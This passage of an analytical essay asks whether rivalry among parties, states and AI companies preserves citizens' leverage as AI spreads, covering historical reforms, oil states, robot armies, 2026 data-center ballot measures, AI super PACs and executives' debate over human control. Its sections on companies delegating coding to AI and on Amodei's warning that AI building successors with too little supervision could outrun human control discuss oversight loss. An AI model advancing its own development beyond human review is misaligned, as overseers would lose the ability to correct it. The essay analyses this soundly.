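Rival politicians often preferred to leave the electorate as it was. From 1859 to 1865, Britain's Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded to keep voting reform out of parliament. Derby's government then passed the 1867 Reform Act. The two parties competed throughout, so competition alone can't explain the change. The Hyde Park riots of 1866 support the view that pressure from outside parliament brought about the reform.

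In Germany, landowners and industrialists had different economic interests, but from the 1870s they governed together in a coalition known as "iron and rye". Landlords also controlled the votes of many rural people, which was easier because people voted aloud. Workers gained little power from this division within the elite.

In 1848 France had rival monarchist factions and a republican one, and none of them favored giving all men the vote. Workers in the streets of Paris forced them to accept it. In 1850 new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon, the president, seized power in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take the vote back once it has given it. If the elite can easily take it back, the vote is not much more reliable than a promise of money.

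Lawmakers also took the vote away from women in New Jersey and in what is now Québec, where some had been voting. Switzerland gave men a lasting right to vote in 1848, and parties there competed for men's votes for more than a century before women could vote nationally in 1971.

A party can gain by taking the vote away from some people as well as by extending it to others. The party with 48 of 100 voters could win by enfranchising 40 outsiders, or by taking the vote from five of its rival's supporters, which would leave it with 48 of 95. Competition gives the party a reason to change the electorate, but whether it enlarges the electorate depends on whom the outsiders would support, how strongly people would resist exclusion, and whether the two parties would rather make a deal.

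Almost every adult citizen in today's democracies can already vote, so parties have few people left to give the vote to. A party that fears losing can offer existing voters more, try to change their opinions, or stop some of them from voting.

### What political scientists expect from AI

Many recent writers are pessimistic because they see elections as only part of what makes governments respond to citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state's need for its citizens may matter more than their votes. In oil states, for example, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil income to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

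Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, expects elites to see voting rights as a burden with no benefit once they no longer need educated workers. His later paper adds that rich people have found democracy easier to accept when they could move their wealth abroad, because this limited how much voters could tax them. Owners of data centers that are as hard to move as oil wells would have more to fear from voters. He also cites a finding that about four in five democracies that begin to slide toward autocracy break down.

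Princeton political scientist Carles Boix argued in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) that elections can restore stability in rich democracies, because politicians who compete for votes have to respond when technology leaves people worse off. He expected poorer countries with weak democratic institutions to do worse. His argument applies even if voters don't have jobs, as long as elections stay free. But he also warned that AI could make it cheaper for governments to monitor and repress people.

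*AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) falls between these views. It argues that AI's need for expensive computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to try to control their regulators. It predicts that this will strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt policies to counter it.

Elections could also stay free while voters lose much of their influence. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a hypothetical referendum in which thousands of AI-generated people, posing as worried mothers and retired soldiers, make it look as if there is a popular consensus. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. Nobody interferes with the count, but voters base their decisions on a largely fake public debate.

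*Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and can pay to change people's opinions. AI makes persuasion cheaper. An elite with no competitor has a reason to keep the public closely divided, because it may later want a different policy. If opinion is split 51 to 49, persuading 2 percent of people reverses the majority. If it is split 80 to 20, the elite must persuade more than 30 percent.

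When two elites compete, the one in power has a reason to build a large, united majority that its rival would struggle to win over. The model doesn't show whether competition leaves the public more or less divided. Both elites need votes, but they may find it easier to change what voters want than to give them what they already want.

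## Has rivalry between states protected their citizens?

States compete mainly through wealth and war rather than for votes, as parties do, but war can also make a ruler depend on ordinary people. European rulers fought one another for centuries, and their wars cost more than they could pay for from their own estates. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that this gave their subjects something to bargain with, and that many citizens' rights began as concessions in return for help in war. A king who wanted soldiers, grain and taxes had to get them from people who could hide their goods, refuse to serve or rebel. Taking these by force was slow and expensive, so kings often made deals instead. They accepted assemblies that voted on taxes and courts that restrained officials, and governments later offered pensions and schools.

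Suppose a king could take 100 a year by force but would spend 40 of it on collectors and garrisons, leaving 60. An assembly of taxpayers offers to pay 80 if the king lets it approve all new taxes. Collecting that would cost only 5, leaving 75. In peacetime the king needs only 50, so he can refuse. If a neighbor arms and he needs 70, he has to accept. The neighbor's army therefore gives the taxpayers leverage over their king, even though the neighbor has no interest in them.

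Many rulers didn't bargain with their subjects. Dutch and English merchants could move or conceal their money, so their governments did better by asking for it. Russia also had dangerous enemies, but it had less trade to tax. The tsars gave land to nobles who served in the army and bound the peasants to that land, leaving them less free. Acemoglu and Robinson observe in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017) that societies under similar outside pressures have developed very different states. In their model, the outcome depends on the contest between rulers and the rest of society, and the most capable states are those whose citizens are strong enough to keep that contest going.

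Some scholars doubt that war made rulers more demanding. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to get all the resources they can, regardless of foreign competition. Competition speeds up centralization only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. The political scientist Michael Desch credits the world wars and the Cold War with strengthening states, but a stronger state can jail dissidents as well as pay pensions. Spruyt adds in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that states outside Europe formed much faster and under very different foreign pressures, so Tilly's account may not apply to them.

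### Railways and the mass army

Tilly's argument depends on how many people a war requires, and that number has changed greatly. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are their averages for years when a great power was at war.

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
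|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to railways. Earlier armies had to carry their food or take it from nearby farms, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could bring food, ammunition and men from far away, and the telegraph let commanders direct them. Later, guided missiles let states destroy distant targets with far fewer people. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.

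To test this explanation, Onorato and colleagues compared wars before and after three dates, allowing for lasting differences between countries. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when modern cruise missiles were arriving, that share fell by a similar amount. They found no significant change after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms.

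They also found that countries with more railway track mobilized more people, while countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. Earlier research suggests that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines instead of building more track, which makes it less likely that the railway result arose because governments that wanted large armies built more of it. There is no similar check for missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970, so the evidence that technology ended the mass army is weaker than the evidence that technology created it.

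Armies of millions needed recruits from every class. Onorato and colleagues call conscription universal when property owners are not exempt and nobody can pay a substitute to serve for them. If military service earned people political rights, the vote should have followed soon after universal conscription. The table compares their dates for universal conscription with the dates when nearly all men could vote in national elections.

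| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905, after a brief attempt in 1793–94 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |

Military service clearly helped men get the vote in Italy and Britain. Under Italy's 1912 law, men under 30 who couldn't read could vote only if they had served in the armed forces. In 1918 Britain let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21. But Japan drafted men for half a century before most of them could vote, and Frenchmen had been voting for decades before the rich had to serve alongside the poor.

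Rights can also take other forms. Onorato and colleagues point out that states have often raised large armies by treating people more equally, without necessarily giving them much political power. In China in the 1940s, Communist soldiers fought while land reform was abolishing landlords' privileges. Peasants gained land and standing, but not free elections.

Dozens of countries became democracies in the three decades after 1970, even though armies were shrinking. People evidently didn't need to be useful as soldiers to gain or keep the vote. But they were still useful as workers and taxpayers, so we can't learn from this period what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

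### Which societies survive competition

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a more general theory, arguing that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves. If a state's form of society makes it much weaker than its rivals, those rivals will eventually conquer it or force it to change. New technology makes new forms of society possible, some of which may be much stronger than the old ones. Whether people benefit depends on what life is like in the forms strong enough to survive.

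The invented scores in this table illustrate the idea.

| Form of society | Quality of life | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Villages without an army | 9 | 3 |
| Landlords with hired troops | 3 | 7 |
| Voters with a citizen army | 6 | 8 |
| Voters with robots | 10 | 9 |
| One ruler with robots | 2 | 12 |

Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within 2 points of the strongest form available. Before robots, the strongest form scores 8, so the landlords and the citizen army survive but the villages don't. The best quality of life among the survivors is 6. Robots make a strength of 10 possible, which raises the minimum for survival from 6 to 10. Only the single ruler meets it, and quality of life falls to 2.

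The result changes if weaker states can survive more easily. If oceans, nuclear weapons or a treaty let a state survive while 5 points weaker than the strongest, voters with robots can keep their society and its score of 10. In a unipolar world, no rival would eliminate any of these forms, so the sole power holder could choose either the best or the worst of them.

Japan once had such a margin because it was an island that rivals could not easily reach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how its rulers restricted firearms and preserved the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class, for more than two centuries. Its isolation stopped protecting it in 1853, when an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years, Japan had a new government committed to copying Western industry and weapons. Dafoe thinks military pressure is much weaker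 today, though politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that a foreign rival will pull ahead.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe use bronze and iron to show how technology can make power more or less centralized. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so only a small elite, fighting from chariots, could have them. This elite dominated the battlefield and the rest of society. Once people learned to work iron, which was much more common, a state could arm a large part of its population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power became less centralized and economic inequality fell.

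Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* gives some support to this account. Bronze requires tin, which elites could monopolize because it came from few places. Around 1200 BCE, the great Bronze Age empires around the Mediterranean shrank or collapsed, and historians suspect that iron helped smaller, more varied states replace them. But a small kingdom can treat its people as badly as an empire, and the Assyrians soon built a huge empire with iron weapons. *Reversals of fortune* (2022) describes participatory government spreading across Iron Age Europe and suggests that people may have been reacting against the autocracies of the Bronze Age, in which case iron was not the only cause.

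AI could resemble bronze if the best weapons need data centers that only a few states or companies can afford. Cheap drones that anyone can build and fly might be more like iron. But a weapon that everyone can afford doesn't necessarily give ordinary people power. A king who wanted a thousand iron swords in battle had to find a thousand willing soldiers, while a government that can buy a million autonomous drones doesn't have to persuade anybody to fly them.

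### Do more rivals mean faster adoption?

This theory implies that states will hurry to adopt useful technology when they have strong rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) tested that prediction on two centuries of history. Most research on technology adoption looks at conditions within countries, but Milner and Solstad looked at concentration, the degree to which a few states hold most of the world's power.

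A common way to measure concentration is to square each state's share of power and add the results. With five equal powers, the total is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one power has 60 percent and four others have 10 percent each, the total is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. With a single power, it is 1.

Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, so it is less likely that new technology was simply redistributing power. Governments' policies to promote technology were related to their worries about growing foreign competition, as one would expect if leaders feared attack or coercion by better-equipped states.

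There are only a few historical cases to test this on, because concentration is the same for every country in a given year and has changed sharply only a few times, such as after 1945 and 1991. Trade, migration and education were changing too. Even so, the result supports the first part of the delegation claim. A world with several AI powers would probably put AI to use faster than a world with one.

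An institution can use AI without giving it control. Suppose two hospitals buy the same software for reading scans. In one, a doctor checks every result and can overrule it. The other dismisses its doctors and acts on the software's results. Both would count as users of the software, but only the second has given up a human veto. Railways and telephones couldn't take over decisions in this way, so data on how fast countries adopted them over the last two centuries can't show how often competition leads governments to give up vetoes.

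Faster adoption of new technology has increased citizens' leverage in some cases and reduced it in others. States that hurried to build railways needed more soldiers, while states that acquired guided missiles needed fewer. Milner and Solstad help explain how quickly states adopt a technology, but the effect on citizens depends on whether it needs many people to operate it.

### Rulers who live on oil

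Some governments already need fairly little from their citizens. Rentier states get most of their public money from outside income, such as oil sales, instead of taxes. Oil states are probably the closest existing test of life under a ruler whose machines produce everything, though *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security forces.

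Citizens of oil-rich states don't all fare alike. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens well-paid government jobs, free health care and cheap housing but little say over who rules. Oil money can therefore pay for comfort without accountability, as AI income does in some of the scenarios, but it doesn't have to destroy political institutions that were already strong.

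Kuwait had an oil-rich ruling family, a dangerous neighbor and, for long periods, a strong parliament. Its National Assembly could question ministers and vote them out of office. The council in the nearby United Arab Emirates, which also has enormous oil wealth, only gives advice. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that the threat from Iraq explains much of this difference.

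The dates fit his argument well. Kuwait became independent in June 1961, and within a week Iraq's leader claimed it as Iraqi territory. British troops arrived to deter an invasion. By the end of the year, Kuwaitis had elected an assembly to help write a constitution, which the ruler approved in 1962. Kuwait couldn't have defeated Iraq even if every citizen had joined the army. But citizens could give the ruler evidence, for themselves and for foreign governments, that Kuwait was a real country whose people wanted its ruling family to stay.

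The same thing happened a generation later. The emir had suspended parliament in 1986. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the ruling family met leading Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in 1991, and Kuwaitis elected a new parliament the following year.

Foreign threats alone weren't enough to make Gulf rulers share power with a parliament. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 1986 while Iran and Iraq were at war next door. The Emirates also faced a threat from Iran, which seized three disputed islands in 1971, but their rulers never created a strong parliament. Kuwait's merchants had organized an elected assembly as early as 1938, before the country exported any oil, so a frightened ruler could respond to an existing demand for representation. The Iraqi threat seems to explain well when Kuwait's rulers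 gave way, but it explains less completely why they faced a movement for representation.

The kind of threat probably mattered too. Iraq denied that Kuwait should exist, which made Kuwaitis' consent valuable in a way that a dispute over islands did not. An AI-rich ruler could be in the same position if a larger neighbor claimed the country and the ruler needed democratic allies to defend it. A ruler whose own machines could deter the neighbor would have less reason to seek anyone's support.

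Kuwaitis kept their parliament, which an emergency had helped create, for two decades after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 removed the threat from Saddam Hussein. In 2024 a new emir suspended it for up to four years, and Kuwaitis couldn't force him to keep it.

Kuwait's foreign residents outnumber its citizens and do most of the work outside government, but they have never had the vote. Employers can replace them with other foreigners, and the state can deport them. Kuwaiti citizens had more influence, even though the economy relied less on their work, because they belonged to the political community whose support the ruling family wanted.

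### Can robots hold territory without consent?

A ruler who did not need workers or taxpayers might still need people to accept the government's authority. In 2026, readers of the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued about whether robots could remove that need too.

The essay begins with the familiar theory that a small class of knights could dominate everyone else when armored horsemen won battles, until guns let large numbers of ordinary men defeat them. It suggests that mass-produced smart weapons could reverse this. Even an unpopular state might be able to make them, robot soldiers would follow orders that people might refuse, and surveillance could make opponents easy to find and kill. Governments could then ignore mass protests, though a skilled hacker or saboteur might still do serious damage.

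One reader objected that longbows and pikes were challenging cavalry by about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, but most of Europe waited centuries longer for democracy. Another argued that cheap, interchangeable soldiers don't gain rights. In this view, rulers share power with skilled fighters who are too numerous to reward one by one and organized enough to make demands, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. A third reader thought the Athenian navy was a better example because its warships needed crews of trained rowers from the middle and lower classes.

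In the longest argument, which was about occupation, a critic of the essay said that the hard part of taking over a country is now getting people to accept the new government, rather than winning battles, because a modern economy produces very little for a ruler whom everyone is trying to sabotage. Robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people that a government is legitimate. A government that shoots protesters at home can end up occupying its own country, and the critic estimated that governments lose such struggles between 5 and 20 percent of the time.

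If a government had a 10 percent chance of losing each struggle with protesters, it would be more likely than not to lose at least one of seven. It might prefer to give protesters some of what they want, which is how they gain power without winning a war. If robots cut the risk to 1 percent, the government could fight 68 times before its chance of having lost at least once reached one-half, and it would have much less reason to compromise.

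Defenders of the essay replied that a ruler may not need the population's economy at all. If robots can guard the mines and factories needed to make more robots, the ruler can withstand a hostile population outside those sites. This could take a much smaller force than controlling the whole country would require. By a common rule of thumb, controlling a rebellious country takes about 20 troops or police for every 1,000 people, or 200,000 for a population of 10 million. Guarding ten large sites with 2,000 robots each would take 20,000 robots.

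The critic doubted that any number of robots could protect those sites from a determined population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone nearby. Mines need roads, power lines and water, which are hard to guard along their whole length. Insurgents who can't capture a mine may still make it useless. A rational ruler would then do better to buy the population's cooperation, perhaps with a share of the income.

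Another reader noticed that the two sides mostly agreed about what robots could do but disagreed about whether a ruler would be willing to commit mass murder. Human soldiers are an unreliable protection because they have sometimes refused to carry out massacres but not always. Replacing them with robots would remove even that protection. The population's safety would then depend on the ruler's conscience, outside intervention, or the population's ability to do damage before it was defeated.

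States may also fight without trying to occupy territory. One reader argued that China could defeat the United States in the Pacific by destroying its ability to build and operate a fleet, without invading the mainland. Winning that kind of war would not require Americans' consent. The critic answered that such attacks can weaken a state abroad but can't decide who governs it, and that the governments that last are those that can keep control at home. This is a good reason to think popular support will remain useful for some time, but only if the people who withdraw it can still disrupt something the government needs.

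The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the question. The essay cites it as a contest between drones and riflemen, but another reader pointed out that both armies use drones and infantry together, and that infantry are as important as ever. People also still build, repair and direct most of the machines. A state that relies on thousands of skilled drone crews has to keep their loyalty. If AI systems did all this work, the state would need only the loyalty of whoever controlled them.

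Rivalry between states could give citizens a little of their leverage back. A rebel group that couldn't build its own drones might get them from a foreign government that wanted to weaken a rival, much as both superpowers armed insurgents during the Cold War. But that government would gain from damaging its rival whether or not the rebels won, and could stop sending drones as soon as it got a better offer.

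## Are AI rivals courting the public or delegating to AI today?

AI companies still need permission to build. Their models run in data centers, which need land, water, a great deal of electricity and usually a local permit. On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of American towns and counties decided whether to restrict these centers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Curi's *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (2026) counts 44, and restrictions won 43 of them, with an average of 75 percent in favor.

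Data centers were already unpopular. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby. More than three-quarters worried about electricity costs.

Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, describes what several towns in Ohio approved.

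| Town | What voters approved | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | A ban on data centers over 25 megawatts, after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus | 79% |
| Trenton | A ban, although Amazon was already building a 250-megawatt campus there | 80% |
| Hubbard | A ban, after which the mayor called a proposed 300-megawatt project dead | 76% |
| Perry | Financial guarantees and noise limits for large developers that want tax breaks | 87% |
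| Grove City | A public vote on any project above a certain size | 55% |

Grove City's measure is the most interesting for citizens' leverage because it gives residents a say in every future large project, so a company has to persuade them each time it wants to build one.

Competition between AI companies probably makes a town's permission worth more, though it didn't put these measures on the ballot. Suppose a new campus would earn a company $3 million a day. A six-month delay would cost it about $550 million, and more if customers left for a competitor, so it could afford to offer the town $50 million. But if five similar towns would take the campus, they compete with each other, and the company need only satisfy the least demanding one. When many towns in a state vote for restrictions at once, companies have fewer alternatives.

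### What the companies offered

The companies had started making better offers before the vote. According to ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, Meta and Amazon each promised $1 billion for communities that host their data centers. Google expected its spending on local programs to reach $1 billion by the end of 2027 and promised to pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of new campuses. Microsoft gave up a couple of local tax breaks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they had stopped asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which had kept some residents from learning about a project until just before a vote on it.

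The sums are small for these companies. The three funds total $3 billion over several years, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Critics have called the payments bribes. President Trump, who supports building the data centers, urged the companies to pay people a "dividend" if they wanted the centers to be popular.

Two days after the election, OpenAI published a compact promising to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its own campuses need. It also promised financial guarantees so that other customers wouldn't have to pay if it canceled a project. OpenAI told Gioino that the compact had taken months to prepare and put existing pledges in writing, so the election can't be the only cause.

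Some of these offers are real concessions. A financial guarantee protects residents even if the company changes its mind, and ending secrecy agreements gives people time to object. Other offers depend on the company's word. Amazon, for example, could spend less on its community fund if opposition faded. Curi cites a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published the month before the election, which found that large technology companies still weren't covering the full infrastructure costs of their data centers and were seeking billions in tax breaks. OpenAI has also started calling data centers "compute campuses", which is plainly advertising. Its head of global affairs said the new name was meant to provoke a conversation.

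There is little evidence that rivalry between AI companies caused these concessions. Five competitors made similar offers within a few weeks, perhaps partly to match each other, but they also faced the same angry voters, which is enough to explain the timing. A company with no competitors would still have needed the permits.

OpenAI has also made a broader offer in a policy paper, which proposes a public wealth fund that would give people a share of the gains from AI. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* objects that the paper says a good deal about sharing money after power has become concentrated, but very little about preventing the concentration. A share of the fund would make people richer, but it wouldn't let them overrule the company.

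### Candidates who changed their positions

The clearest case of rivalry leading someone to court the public comes from party politics. David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, initially opposed any moratorium on data centers. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. Crowley then backed a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and he won the election.

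Something similar may have happened in Texas, where the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centers in August. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had made data centers part of her campaign and called on him to impose a moratorium. Abbott still lost the election. He may also have had other reasons for the pause, such as the strain on the grid, so this case is weaker than Crowley's.

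Of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races called by early November, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. These are promises, but some winners will have the power to act on them. Democrats took control of Georgia's electricity regulator for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which power bills were a major issue.

AI's effect on the midterm results is easy to overstate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favored data centers, so most of those who lost in a Democratic year would have had such records whatever voters thought of AI. Showing that AI hurt them would require comparing them with Republicans who won in similar districts. The Associated Press also noted that data centers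 weren't among the top issues for most voters.

### Money aimed at voters

AI companies' backers also tried to influence who won by giving to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the president of OpenAI and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic backs the other network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

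Rivalry caused part of this spending, since Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had coauthored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his primary, more than two-fifths of their total primary spending. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

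But the money paid for campaigns about candidates and gave voters nothing directly, so it was hardly courting them. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the networks backed by OpenAI's and Andreessen Horowitz's leaders aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. Public First could fairly reply that it was supporting rules many voters want, but both sides were still trying to change what voters would choose.

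They had limited success. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which Sledge connects to the public's dislike of AI. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, its largest sum on a competitive November race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

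High win rates can hide failures like these. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A lawmaker who sees only the overall record might fear such a network more than its influence on voters justifies.

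### The argument over who stays in charge

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies also competed over who was more committed to human control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Two rival leaders criticized this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called the idea of a gradual handover terrible.

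Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He accused his competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

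Amodei is a competitor too, and his company had gone public the week before, so he had his own reasons to reassure people. But his test is still a good one. A company that took human control more seriously than its competitors might require a person to approve more of its AI's actions, or let outsiders stop a release. None of the executives announced anything like this during the argument.

Rivalry probably sharpened the argument, because a company can present itself as more committed to human control only if it has another to compare itself with. The companies also had a reason to reassure the public that didn't depend on rivals, since some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would add to the backlash against AI. Politicians were already taking up the theme. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said in the same week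 that God gave dominion over the Earth to humans, not to robots or agents. So far, citizens have mostly gained public statements that they can hold the companies to later.

### Delegation inside the companies

While their leaders argued, the companies were delegating much of their own work to AI. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and is speeding up work on its successors.

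Engineers can still reject code they dislike, but reviewing it takes time. If an engineer can carefully review 500 lines a day and the AI produces 5,000, either nine-tenths of the code goes in without careful review or the company gives up most of the extra speed. Amodei himself warned that if AI builds new models with too little supervision, its abilities could advance too fast for people to control.

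Competition pushes companies to choose the faster option, but a company with no competitors would also use an AI that programmed faster and more cheaply than its staff. The amount of code AI writes is therefore poor evidence that rivalry causes delegation. Better evidence would be a company that wanted to keep a human check but dropped it because a competitor had.

There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic and OpenAI, two close competitors, both moved to slow AI development in September 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, though he also sees other forces pushing for acceleration. The two companies can evidently agree, at least publicly, that they are moving too fast. Their agreement would face a harder test if a third company didn't slow down.

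Some employees can also still make executives listen. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, describe a small group of leading researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere who have challenged their executives and made negotiations with the government harder. The companies need these people to build better models, and competitors would hire them. Rivalry therefore increases workers' leverage, but only for a few of the most sought-after scientists.

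### A contract that one company refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 is the best single case for comparing the two claims. The department wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

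OpenAI said its agreement also protected against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened the wording after criticism. So OpenAI did not simply accept everything Anthropic had refused. The companies disagreed partly about whether a supplier should write its own limits into a contract or rely on existing law and technical safeguards.

Rivalry clearly made Anthropic's refusal less effective, because the government could turn to a competitor. With only one possible supplier, it would have had to bargain with that company, compel it or do without. The same could happen to any company that tried to protect citizens by refusing to sell a government something, as long as another company could supply it.

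The public's response worked in the opposite direction. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and some people canceled their ChatGPT subscriptions in protest. People could punish one company and reward another only because they had a choice. They could affect the companies' income from consumers, but they had no comparable way, except through elections, to change what the department would do with the AI it bought.

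Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons wasn't absolute either. Mills notes that Amodei said in February that such weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. Although he had just refused to supply them, his reasoning matches the delegation claim. He would prefer to keep people in control of weapons but might give that up if a rival did.

Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Several countries have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches, so rivalry hasn't yet removed that check. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge. The Soviet Union built a system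 to help automate retaliation, and a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to do the same with AI.

### Promises and rules loosened in the name of competition

In February, the same month as its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, even if other developers didn't pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In place of the commitment, it promised regular public reports on risk.

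This is fairly strong evidence that rivalry loosens safety commitments, because the company gave its competitors' behavior as a reason. The same reasoning appears in the delegation game between East and West. A company might also cite competitors to justify something it wanted to do for money. Still, a company gives up much less by promising to pause when nobody else can take the lead, so competitors very likely made some difference.

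Politicians have used a similar argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such proposals, that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

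Abiri doubts that sacrificing oversight achieves much. He argues that AI leads have lasted months, while the loss of oversight could be permanent, and that clear rules can attract investment by making it less risky. He also thinks the argument for deregulation persists because it suits people who would want less regulation anyway. Companies like freedom from oversight, and politicians like simple stories. If he is right, rivalry with China is partly a cause of deregulation and partly an excuse for it, and the two are hard to separate. One clue would be whether companies stopped asking for looser rules when the foreign competitor fell behind.

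The rival may also be less of a threat than the argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. A government that believes it is in a race can weaken its safeguards even if its rival isn't racing. The rival could then see those safeguards disappear and start to hurry, which would make the belief true.

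The Senate vote also shows that fear of a powerful rival doesn't always decide policy. The ban failed even though its supporters could point to China. State governments wanted to keep their authority, and many of the senators who voted to remove the ban answer to voters who want protection from AI.

### What people are still needed for

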